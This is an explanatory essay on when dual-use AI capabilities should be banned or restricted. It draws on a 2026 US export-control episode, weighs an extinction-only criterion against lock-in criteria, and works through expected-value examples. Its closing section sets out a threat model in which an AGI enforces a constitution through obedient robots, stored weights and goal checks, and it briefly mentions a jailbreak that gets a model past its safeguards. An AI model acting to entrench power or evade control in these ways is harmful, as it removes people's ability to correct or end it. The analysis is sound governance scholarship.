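# Criteria for Banning or Restricting Dual-Use AI Capabilities by Their Potential for Catastrophe

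## What is being decided, and the terms it needs

A dual-use AI capability is something an AI system can do that serves both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. For example, a system that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. Some dual-use capabilities offer large benefits but could also contribute to a catastrophe. A legislature, a regulator or the company that built the system must decide whether to ban such a capability, restrict it or leave it alone. A ban prohibits everyone from building, holding or using the capability, with narrow stated exceptions. A restriction allows it under conditions, such as required safeguards, a licence or limits on who may use it.

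The US government hurriedly made a decision of this kind in June 2026. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), its safeguards stop everyday users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. A sister model with fewer guardrails, Mythos 5, went only to selected organisations. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withhold both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

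Anthropic and the US government disagree about why the government ordered access to Fable 5 suspended. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do and defenders do every day. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Because Anthropic is an interested party and the official is unnamed, neither account settles whether the order was right.

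It is hard to see what would settle the dispute over the order. Transformer complained in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that the order rested on no formal testing and no agreed thresholds for what makes a model too dangerous to release, though it thought some licensing regime might be necessary. The economist Tyler Cowen, who sits on an Anthropic advisory board, was more hostile, warning in *A Dangerous Turn in AI Regulation* that moves like this one could cripple AI progress. The government had not publicly given a criterion, meaning a reason-giving test for whether a capability should be banned or restricted. Nor had it given a threshold, the measurable point at which a criterion counts as met and a duty begins. Criteria and thresholds rarely match exactly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought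 to draw scrutiny and what can be measured.

### Capability, model, use, outcome

A rule can restrict a capability, a model, a use or an outcome, and the June case shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the worry is that Fable 5 will find software flaws for attackers. A rule on the capability would forbid any AI system to find exploitable flaws. It would cover every model that can do this, but it would also take the tool away from defenders. The actual order applied to two named models. If Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5, a rival model from OpenAI, could do the same work, the order did little to hinder attackers, while a customer base that Anthropic puts at hundreds of millions lost a general-purpose product.

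A rule on use would forbid breaking into a computer without the owner's permission, whatever tool the intruder uses. Defenders would keep their tool, but so would intruders until somebody caught them. A rule on the outcome would name a harm, such as a regional blackout, and make the developer answerable for it. The developer would then have to work out which capabilities and uses could lead to that harm. For the largest harms, such a rule may come too late, since no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

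Legislators mix these objects. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, targeted an outcome, "critical harms", which meant mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. But it applied only to models whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses the bill to show how quickly a rule on models can go out of date. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outdid many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather place duties on the large companies at the frontier, identified for instance by their yearly spending on research. That would establish whom the rule binds, but the rule would still need to specify what those companies may not do.

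Another common view is that governments should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, argues in response that regulators in many other fields combine rules at several stages of a product's life, and that developers are better placed than downstream users to judge what a system can do.

A rule against a capability can be difficult to satisfy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could assure rivals that it will not use powerful AI to overwhelm them, distinguishes a guarantee that a system lacks a capability from a guarantee that it will not use the capability even when its operator asks. The capabilities in question may emerge as a by-product of general ability, so a developer who promises that a system lacks them has to remove or suppress them. Constraints broad enough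 to do that might also keep the system from helping with beneficial science. Even successful removal eliminates only one of the conditions for harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves", because harm also requires an attacker, a target and a weak defence.

### What the terms mean

"Dual-use" has several official meanings. *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the European think tank CFG, starts from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that 42 countries recognise, under which the term covers items with both civilian and military purposes. A US rule on pathogen research uses it more broadly, for research that might affect public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. A US executive order on AI applied the term to general-purpose models because they might help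 with bioweapons, exploit software flaws, deceive the public or copy themselves, while the EU AI Act does not use it for models. The distinction between civilian and military purposes fits AI poorly because some dangerous uses are not military, such as a terrorist attack with a pathogen or police surveillance of a whole city. The wider sense, which a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment describes as "both beneficial and potentially risk-inducing", suits the problem better.

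A case from 2022 shows how close the two purposes can be. Researchers changed an AI system that designs non-toxic drug molecules so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reports that within six hours the system had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the known nerve agent VX. These were designs, and someone would still have had to make and deliver the chemicals.

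A catastrophe is harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity can recover. Each law or framework sets its own minimum. COVID-19, which killed millions, was a catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, a definition that draws heavily on the work of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. The clearest example is extinction, the death of every human being, which would happen if an engineered pathogen reached every population and left no survivors. Hendrycks and colleagues also count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, because humanity could not recover from it.

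Lock-in is a state in which a set of institutions, values or rulers becomes very hard to change for a very long time. A government would achieve it if automated surveillance let it find every opponent before they could organise. The term is neutral, since a constitution that protected everyone's freedom and that nobody could amend would also be lock-in, and many people would welcome it. A bad long-run state is a lasting future in which humanity survives but lives far worse than it could, or in which there is great suffering. This can happen without lock-in, for example if civilisation collapsed and the survivors' descendants farmed at the edge of hunger for ever after.

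So the terms overlap but are not equivalent. A pandemic that kills millions is a catastrophe, but it is not existential if societies rebuild afterwards. Even the Black Death, which killed 200 million people by the figure Hendrycks and colleagues give, was not existential. A permanent world dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe, a lock-in and a bad long-run state without any mass death. A law that defined catastrophe only by deaths and financial losses would not cover it. Permanence also matters, because a dictatorship that falls after sixty years does enormous harm but still leaves humanity a future. Nobody living in its tenth year could be sure whether it would last.

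### From reporting duties to a ban

Measures of varying strictness fall between leaving a capability alone and banning it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for US federal law from the advocacy group ARI, includes several of the less strict ones. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo government examination and report quarterly on how far AI is automating their own research. The government could also issue an emergency order halting development or release immediately, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court.

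The middle rungs limit who can use a system. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, and Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public in September. Both companies chose these limits themselves, but the state can also impose them. The June order worked as a licence requirement, which the Commerce Department dropped after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6, officials would approve access customer by customer, according to press reports quoted by the blogger thezvi in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually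 Access GPT-5.6*.

| Measure | What it requires | Who can still use the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | The developer tells the government what its systems can do and when that changes | Everyone |
| Published safety framework | The developer states which risks it tests for and how it will respond to the results | Everyone |
| Outside examination | Government or accredited examiners test the system and inspect the developer's practices | Everyone, unless the examiners find a fault |
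| Required safeguards | The developer blocks dangerous requests or sends them to a weaker model | Everyone, apart from the blocked requests |
| Limited access | The developer admits only vetted users | Vetted users |
| Licence | The developer needs state approval for a release or for each customer | Those whom the approval covers |
| Temporary halt | The developer stops work or withdraws the system until the order lapses or a court ends it | Nobody, for the time being |
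| Ban | Nobody may build, hold or use it | Only those within the stated exceptions |

A regulator can combine these rungs, or decide in advance when to move to a stricter one. The Carnegie primer calls the latter an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer pauses if they are not. How severe a rung is depends on its details. For example, a licence that the state grants to every applicant restricts less than a list of five approved users.

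It also depends on the release condition, meaning who can use a model and how: internal use at the developer, vetted users, public access or downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, so required safeguards offer little protection once a developer has published the weights. An order against public release does not restrict the developer's own use. thezvi quotes a commentator who objected to the GPT-5.6 arrangement for this reason, saying it slows releases but not training.

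Red lines are the strictest limits, meant to hold no matter what benefit would come from crossing them. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, whose drafters treated some risks as unmanageable. The EU AI Act applies similar reasoning to a category of "unacceptable risk".

### Three capabilities to test a rule on

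Most people think first of AI helping someone make dangerous pathogens. The same knowledge of biology also speeds up research that could save lives. The fear is that an AI system will give a would-be attacker the expert advice they lack, and the Carnegie primer builds its sample commitment around a system that gives a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They argued in 2023 that AI assistants could raise that number by orders of magnitude, which was a conjecture at the time. There is better evidence for how fast a pathogen can spread. By the figures they cite, the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus reached a quarter of Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its detection.

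An autonomous cyberattack is an intrusion that an AI system plans and carries out with little human help. Benefit and harm are hardest to separate here, because a defender has to find a flaw before repairing it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that refusing whole topics is too crude a policy, since the same assistance helps both attackers and defenders. According to Jackson and colleagues, AI could make attacks worse by making each step more likely to succeed, allowing more attempts in a given time, enabling novices to take part, and making the stages of an attack easier to coordinate. How much each of these matters depends on the kind of attack.

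Automated surveillance of a whole population differs from the other two capabilities because its most likely abuser is a government. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reports that people have justified facial recognition as a way to identify fallen soldiers and document war crimes, and defend counterterrorism uses in similar terms. These benefits come from looking for particular people, and it is doubtful how many of them require watching everybody. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rulers could use mass surveillance and censorship to concentrate power irreversibly. Surveillance also fits existing schemes least well of the three. ARI's list of risks that every safety framework must address includes weapons, cyber offence and large-scale manipulation, but not surveillance. Yet its use is in dispute. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove,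 2026) reports that the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

### The order of the decision

Anyone who sets or judges a rule on a dual-use capability must first decide whether only extinction can justify a ban, or whether lock-in and other bad long-run states count as well. If lock-in counts, the regulator also needs a way to tell whether a given capability could cause it. The next step is to estimate the added harm, which is the expected harm with the capability available minus the expected harm without it. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the flaw-finding that alarmed the government in June added almost no harm. The regulator then weighs the added harm against the benefits, which is awkward when the chance of catastrophe is small and the benefits are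 large, and chooses between a ban and some form of restriction. The remaining tasks are to word the prohibition, set a threshold that a test can check, and decide who applies the rule and who may correct or lift it.

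## Should human extinction be the only outcome that justifies a ban?

The narrowest criterion with serious arguments behind it would allow bans only on capabilities that could help cause human extinction. A regulator could still restrict a capability because it threatened millions of deaths or a lasting dictatorship, but could not ban it for those reasons. The arguments for this criterion come mostly from moral philosophy, but they support a wider rule.

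### Why extinction might be in a class of its own

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the surviving 1% could still have almost all of human history ahead of them. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

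Parfit guessed right about most people. In a study reported by the British Psychological Society, researchers gave members of the British public a version of his comparison, with 80% dead instead of 99%. Fewer than a quarter thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater difference. Yet almost 80% of participants called extinction bad, and they strongly agreed that humanity should prevent it. Public opinion would therefore support banning anything that might cause extinction, but it doesn't support limiting bans to that outcome.

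Parfit expected two different groups to share his view. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would count all the happiness that future people never get to have. Others care little about that sum and value science, art and progress towards a just world community. They would object to extinction because the highest achievements in these areas lie in future centuries. This second group's reasons apply just as well to a permanent dictatorship that stifled inquiry and justice, even if it killed nobody.

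In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss by supposing that humanity could one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies with about 10^13 stars, and that an average star could sustain 10^10 people. Every second of delay then forgoes more than 10^13 lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By this reckoning, a ban that delayed a useful technology for twenty years would be worth the delay if it lowered the risk even slightly.

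Bostrom later offered a rule of thumb called maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. His definition of existential catastrophe covers more than extinction, though maxipok is often mistaken for a rule about extinction alone. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) divides existential catastrophes into three types: extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but stays "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Ord does not treat extinction as the only one that matters, but he told the Los Angeles Review of Books that it is the "most striking and most graspable" of the three, which may be why it dominates public debate.

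### The practical appeal, and where it gives out

A regulator may have more practical reasons to ban only capabilities that could cause human extinction. Extinction is indisputably irreversible, whereas experts could argue for decades about whether a dictatorship will last. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. A regulator also needs no theory of the good society to recognise it, which matters because a ministry with the power to ban whatever leads to a "bad future" could ban whatever its ministers disliked. Philosophers find the narrow concept useful too. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys four approaches to defining the term "existential catastrophe" and starts with the one that equates it with human extinction.

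The view that human extinction would be bad is widely but not universally held. Antinatalists think it is wrong to bring people into existence. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) describes their position as one on which choosing extinction would be obligatory, even if the people who would otherwise have lived would have been happy and made nobody else worse off. Few regulators will accept this position, but the judgement that extinction is bad is still a moral premise like any other, and a regulator who relies on it has to be able to explain why it is true.

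The extinction-only rule is hard to justify. If extinction is bad because it kills everyone alive, then a war that kills 99% of people is about 99% as bad, and it makes no sense to reserve bans for outcomes that also kill the last 1%. If extinction is bad because it destroys the future, then any other outcome that ruins the future just as permanently equally justifies a ban. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes even Bostrom's wider definition for setting the bar "unnecessarily high", since it treats disasters that cause mass suffering but leave survivors as less important. That criticism applies more strongly to a rule that counts only extinction.

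An extinction-only rule has one good defence, the claim that nothing except extinction is permanent. On this view, dictatorships, world wars and changes in values all fade eventually, however important they seem at the time. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi call this view persistence scepticism and point out that it would justify something close to an extinction-only rule, which is to maximise the chance that human-originating civilisation survives. But they add that this rule would give no reason to prevent AI systems from killing every human and carrying civilisation on without them, because that civilisation would have survived.

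MacAskill and Assadi reject persistence scepticism because advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and they think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. That estimate is a judgement, and sceptics can point to a long record of fallen empires. But an extinction-only rule is justified only if the sceptics are almost certainly right, because even a small chance that some regime would last for ever is enough reason to consider lock-in when deciding on a ban.

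### Futures that people survive

The alternative is to ask what each future would be worth. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes surviving, or avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction, from flourishing, or how good the future is if humanity survives. In its example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but the surviving future is only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would add 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%), while making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much.

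The comparison also applies to harm. On MacAskill's numbers, a capability that lowered the value of futures in which humanity survives from 10% to 9% of the best possible future would do as much harm as one that lowered the chance of survival from 80% to 72%. The inputs are his own opinions, and he calls the 36-fold figure an illustration. He also acknowledges that work on flourishing may be much less tractable, and considers this the strongest argument against his view. That objection is weaker for bans, because a regulator doesn't need to know how to build an excellent society to ban a tool that would entrench a tyrant.

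MacAskill and Assadi use a different example against maxipok. Small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the world's governments can reduce this century's risk of extinction from 1% to 0% by forming a strong world government. Doing so would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% worse at all times. They split the effect of any action into two parts:

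EV = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

Here P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x marks the action, and b marks the baseline of doing nothing. If a good future is worth 1, forming the world government gains 0.01 by improving safety and loses 0.05 by making the future worse. Someone who followed maxipok would still form the government, despite the net loss of 0.04.

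Maxipok would give the right answer if possible futures fell into two clusters, one nearly worthless and the other nearly ideal, and no action could produce anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, compares reaching a near-best future to sailing for an uninhabited island, which helps explain why someone might believe in Dichotomy. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best course over time, like a ship with excellent navigation. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it to keep his present aims.

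A near-best future might also be easy to reach, because value could have an upper limit low enough for any free and prosperous society to come close to it. If a hundred billion people were living wonderfully happy lives on an Earth that had recovered from environmental damage, few of us would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better. But even if goodness has an upper limit, bad futures could still differ enormously in how bad they are.

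A believer in Dichotomy could also hold that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than ordinary uses, so that any other future is worth roughly nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. They argue that even if it is true, different groups may divide the available resources, and the value of the future would then depend on each group's share.

The best reply to MacAskill and Assadi accepts much of this. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, expects that most lock-ins with predictable long-run effects would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been. Such lock-ins already count as existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would mean trying to prevent them. If the commenter is right, maxipok will seldom mislead us, but that does not justify a rule that counts only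 extinction.

### Futures worse than extinction

Some futures might be worse than no future at all. MacAskill and Assadi imagine all the resources of the solar system being used to keep a huge number of beings alive for a very long time in excruciating suffering. Philosophers call the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale an s-risk, and MacAskill accepts that s-risks might be the top priority given some values. An extinction-only rule would never allow a ban on the basis of s-risks.

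How much weight futures worse than extinction deserve depends partly on whether badness has a limit. Parfit thought it has none, because more uncompensated suffering always makes things worse and the badness of additional suffering never declines. He also saw a danger in combining unlimited badness with a cap on goodness, which could imply that a vast population with ten billion good lives for every wretched one is worse than an empty world. Using an estimate of roughly 10^22 reachable star systems, MacAskill and Assadi similarly find that if goodness had a low cap and badness had none, a probability above one in 10^22 of the worst future would make human survival bad in expectation. Regulators should be suspicious of any criterion that depends on such a tiny probability.

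A cruel government that lasts is the less exotic case. During the Cold War, people argued over whether it was better to be "red or dead", meaning to live under communism or die in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) objected that this comparison was too narrow to support an argument against nuclear deterrence, because it left out people in other countries and, above all, future generations. Including future generations makes both outcomes look worse, because extinction would prevent them from existing and a permanent regime would force them to live under it. Judging such a regime to be worse than extinction doesn't make extinction acceptable, since a regulator can ban the capabilities that lead to either.

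### A worked example with invented numbers

Let the expected future be worth 1 and extinction be worth 0. Capability A adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction. Capability B adds three points to the risk of a permanent regime whose future is worth 0.1, so the expected loss is 0.03 × (1 − 0.1). Capability C adds ten points to the risk of a permanent order only somewhat worse, with a future worth 0.7.

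| Capability | Added risk | Value of the bad outcome | Expected loss | Under an extinction-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 point of extinction | 0 | 0.010 | Ban |
| B | 3 points of a permanent regime | 0.1 | 0.027 | No ban |
| B, with a crueller regime | 3 points of a permanent regime | −0.5 | 0.045 | No ban |
| C | 10 points of a somewhat worse permanent order | 0.7 | 0.030 | No ban |

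A regulator who counts only extinction would ban A but allow B, even though B does 2.7 times as much damage, or 4.5 times as much if the regime is crueller.

The result depends on the probabilities, the value of the regime's future and whether the regime is permanent. If that future is worth 0.1, B is worse than A only if it adds more than about 1.1 percentage points of risk. If B adds three points, it is worse than A as long as the regime's future is worth less than two thirds of the expected future. Permanence is the most fragile input. If the three points are the risk that the regime takes power, and only one such regime in three would last forever, B's expected loss drops to 0.009, slightly less than A's, excluding the harm done by the regimes that fall.

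Nobody can measure these inputs well, which is the strongest practical objection to counting B at all. But the probability of extinction in A is also a guess, since nobody has observed a human extinction. A regulator who leaves B out because its numbers are uncertain is in effect setting its loss to zero, which is less plausible than almost any other estimate.

Capability C shows that replacing "extinction" with "existential catastrophe" does not remove the problem. A future worth 0.7 is not a dystopia in Ord's sense, so a regulator who used his three types would ban B but allow C, even though C's expected loss is slightly larger than that of the milder version of B. MacAskill and Assadi propose the "grand challenge" as a guide to what altruists should work on. They define it as an event around which decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. That threshold would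 be far too low for bans, because a determined official could claim a 0.1% effect for almost any important technology.

### If future people count for less

All these calculations give great weight to people who do not yet exist. In *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, a dialogue on the blog Cold Takes, one speaker compares preventing 10,000 untimely deaths today with cutting extinction risk by 1% of 1% of 1% of 1%, which would help about 100 million people, nearly all of them potential. A reader who thinks that nobody is harmed by never being born will prefer to prevent the deaths.

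Bostrom considered a utilitarian who cares mainly about people who exist now or will exist anyway. Extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. He called preventing it "a very important but not completely dominating concern", in the same range as world poverty and disease. On his figures, one percentage point of extinction risk means an expected loss of 2.4 billion years of life, equivalent to 60 million deaths. Capability A would therefore still be a strong candidate for a ban on this view. But extinction would lose its special status, because a pandemic that killed 99% of people would be nearly as bad as one that killed everybody.

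Capability B is harder to assess on this view. A lasting regime would change who meets whom and which children are born, so most people in its later centuries would never have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, the regime has not made them worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. He was sure there was a moral objection to policies that ruin the distant future this way, but admitted he had not found the principle behind it. Even setting those later people aside, B can be worse than A. If the regime removed half the value of everyone's remaining years, three percentage points of risk would lower the expected value of living people's remaining years by 1.5%, compared with 1% for A. If the regime removed only a fifth, the reduction would be 0.6%.

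Bostrom also found a reason for a person-affecting utilitarian to want faster progress. If people now alive have some chance of living to enjoy radically better technology, delay deprives them of that chance. A ban on a capability that speeds up medical research would therefore have a much greater downside for a person-affecting utilitarian than for someone who counts all future generations equally.

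### If the future is likely to be short

Many people who think preventing existential catastrophe is astronomically important also think the risk is high. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the second belief undermines the first, because saving humanity now achieves less if it is likely to perish later anyway. He accepts for the sake of argument that future people matter, but disputes how many of them there are likely to be.

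How much an extra percentage point of extinction risk matters this century depends on the risk in later centuries. Suppose every century that humanity survives has the same value, and every later century carries a 20% risk of extinction. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect five centuries in all, counting this one. An extra percentage point of risk now therefore shortens humanity's expected survival by 0.05 of a century, or five years. If the later risk were one in 100,000 per century, the same percentage point would shorten it by 100,000 years. Even low risks build up over time. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* calculates that a 0.001% risk per thousand years would leave a chance of about 0.0045% of surviving for a billion years.

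The usual answer is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. *High risk, low reward* treats this as the best reply but finds the evidence for it weak. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) doubts only the arguments that do not appeal to AI, which leaves open the possibility that advanced AI would make the world much safer. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20% or more, according to a summary of Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*. Humanity would need to cut the risk per century to nearly one in a million to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting until the Earth becomes less habitable. The same summary reports that Thorstad criticizes Millett and Snyder-Beattie's much-cited estimate of the cost-effectiveness of preventing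 extinction by disease for omitting background risk.

Thorstad's argument is a good reason not to treat a tiny extinction risk as outweighing every benefit. It gives little support to the extinction-only rule, because a short future reduces the damage from both A and B. A regime that would have ruled for a billion years rules for only five centuries if humanity dies out at that point. The ranking of A and B changes only if the regime alters the background risk, for example by keeping its subjects alive for longer. Longer survival would make a mildly bad regime look better and a hellish one look worse.

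### The dispute over present harms

In May 2023 a group of AI researchers and company leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, objected that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. AI was already causing concentrated harm, they wrote, and would worsen inequality and undermine freedom in the hands of power-hungry governments and unscrupulous companies. They expected that a person with an AI system would be able to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. They also noted that the industry leaders who signed were well placed to gain power from AI and had proposed rules that would cement their position.

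They argued that any signatory who believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down the data centres at once. Since the signatories had not, they presumably thought that runaway AI was still some way off. That inference was fair in 2023, but it depended on a forecast made three years before Claude Fable 5, and a regulator would have to make the forecast again with current systems. A company's conduct is also weak evidence of what it believes, since it might keep going because it expects its rivals to.

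The philosopher Crary (2023) examines the funding of longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future matter most. She lists large grants to organisations connected with MacAskill, including $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advises. Journalists had accused longtermists of indulging the techno-utopian fantasies of rich donors while ignoring where the wealth came from. Crary thinks that charge is correct but "desperately incomplete". The source of a movement's funding does not disprove its arguments, but it does give a regulator reason to check who would profit from a proposed rule, especially one proposed by the firms it would govern.

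Lazar and colleagues were arguing about priorities, where one problem can take attention away from another. The conflict is milder with bans, because one statute can prohibit help with pathogens and also limit police surveillance. Their worry about who controls AI is a reason to widen the criterion. They want to stop governments and companies from accumulating power because it harms people now, while MacAskill and Assadi want to stop it because it might become permanent, so both groups would object to capability B.

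### The three capabilities under each view

A regulator can act without choosing a single set of values, since several of these views recommend the same bans. The table applies these views to the capabilities from the previous section.

| What the regulator counts | Help with making pathogens | Autonomous cyberattack | Surveillance of a whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | Ban if a pathogen could kill everyone | Almost never a ban | No ban |
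| All three of Ord's types | Ban also if a pandemic could cause permanent collapse | Ban only if an attack could cause permanent collapse | Ban if it could make a dystopia permanent |
| Expected value of the long-run future | Include lasting damage to the societies that survive | Include any lasting shift in who holds power | A ban is possible even if the lasting order is only somewhat worse |
| People now alive | Count the deaths, whether or not anyone survives | Count the deaths and losses | Count the years that living people would spend under it |
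| Present harms and who holds power | Act on misuse that current systems allow | Act on attacks that are already possible | Act now against governments and companies that abuse it |

Help with making pathogens is a candidate for a ban in every row of the table, but the extinction-only rule sets a much heavier burden of proof. A regulator would have to show that a disease could reach isolated islands and kill people with natural resistance, even though a disease that killed half of humanity would be the worst event in history.

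The long-run case for a ban is weakest for cyberattack capabilities. The unrecoverable collapse that Ord described to the Los Angeles Review of Books involves a ruined environment as well as a fallen civilisation, and malicious software does not ruin the environment by itself. Unless an attack could trigger a nuclear war or something comparable, the argument for a ban must rest on harm to people alive today.

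The views differ most on surveillance. A regulator who counted only extinction would permit it and might have reason to require it, because watching everyone is one way to catch someone making a pathogen. MacAskill and Assadi describe a world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a lasting loss of freedom. This regulator would give that loss no weight, however large it was.

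## Judging whether a capability could lock in a bad future

Rulers have long tried to make their arrangements outlive them, and almost all have failed. To judge whether an AI capability could cause lock-in, a regulator has to know what usually brings such arrangements down and whether the capability would prevent that.

Researchers define lock-in in several ways. *What is lock in* compares some of them, including one from the physicist Jess Riedel that requires a single decision-making body at the top of the world order, with values that never change. Riedel later wrote *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, which uses a looser definition: a feature of society becomes locked in when there was real uncertainty about how it would turn out in the long run and most of that uncertainty disappears. William MacAskill prefers this version in *Persistent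 Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, because rulers may be able to change course but never do so. He also acknowledges that no sharp line separates lock-in from other lasting effects. A regulator should therefore ask how long a state of affairs would probably last, and not only whether anyone could in theory end it.

### How AI could make a regime last

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that succession did much to soften totalitarian regimes. The Soviet Union became milder after Stalin, and China became milder after Mao. Rulers also depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, and they have foreign rivals who may defeat them or show their subjects a better life.

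Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, could overcome all of these obstacles. Forethought retells their argument through an example. Suppose one country, company or alliance dominates the world militarily and wants a particular constitution to hold for ever. It could take these steps:

1. Train an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
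2. Give the AGI the means of enforcement, either by letting it run the country or by making every military and police robot obey the constitution. The robots would also stop anyone from building robots that don't.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so that no single disaster destroys them all.
4. Reload the original copy from time to time, and use it to check whether AGIs that have gone on learning still have the goals they started with.

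The last two steps preserve goals in a way that no human institution can. Lawyers argue about what the framers of the US Constitution meant because the framers are dead, and MacAskill compares consulting the stored AGI to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them. Rulers might also preserve themselves. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

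The second step removes the need for human cooperation. A dictator today needs many thousands of people to carry out his orders, and a regime can collapse in days if they stop. Robots that obey the constitution would not desert or take pity on a crowd. Later, a regime might be able to choose the preferences of future people and AI systems. MacAskill thinks such a dictatorship would not need to watch its citizens, because it would have designed them to approve of it.

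A regime that already rules the world has no foreign rivals to overthrow it. A smaller regime could also last if defence became so much easier than attack that nobody could overthrow it, or if it signed a treaty with its rivals that AGIs enforced on both sides. Most other shocks would become rarer too. Advanced technology would protect the regime against natural disasters and its leaders' own mistakes, and once scientists had discovered nearly everything, no new invention would upset the balance of power.

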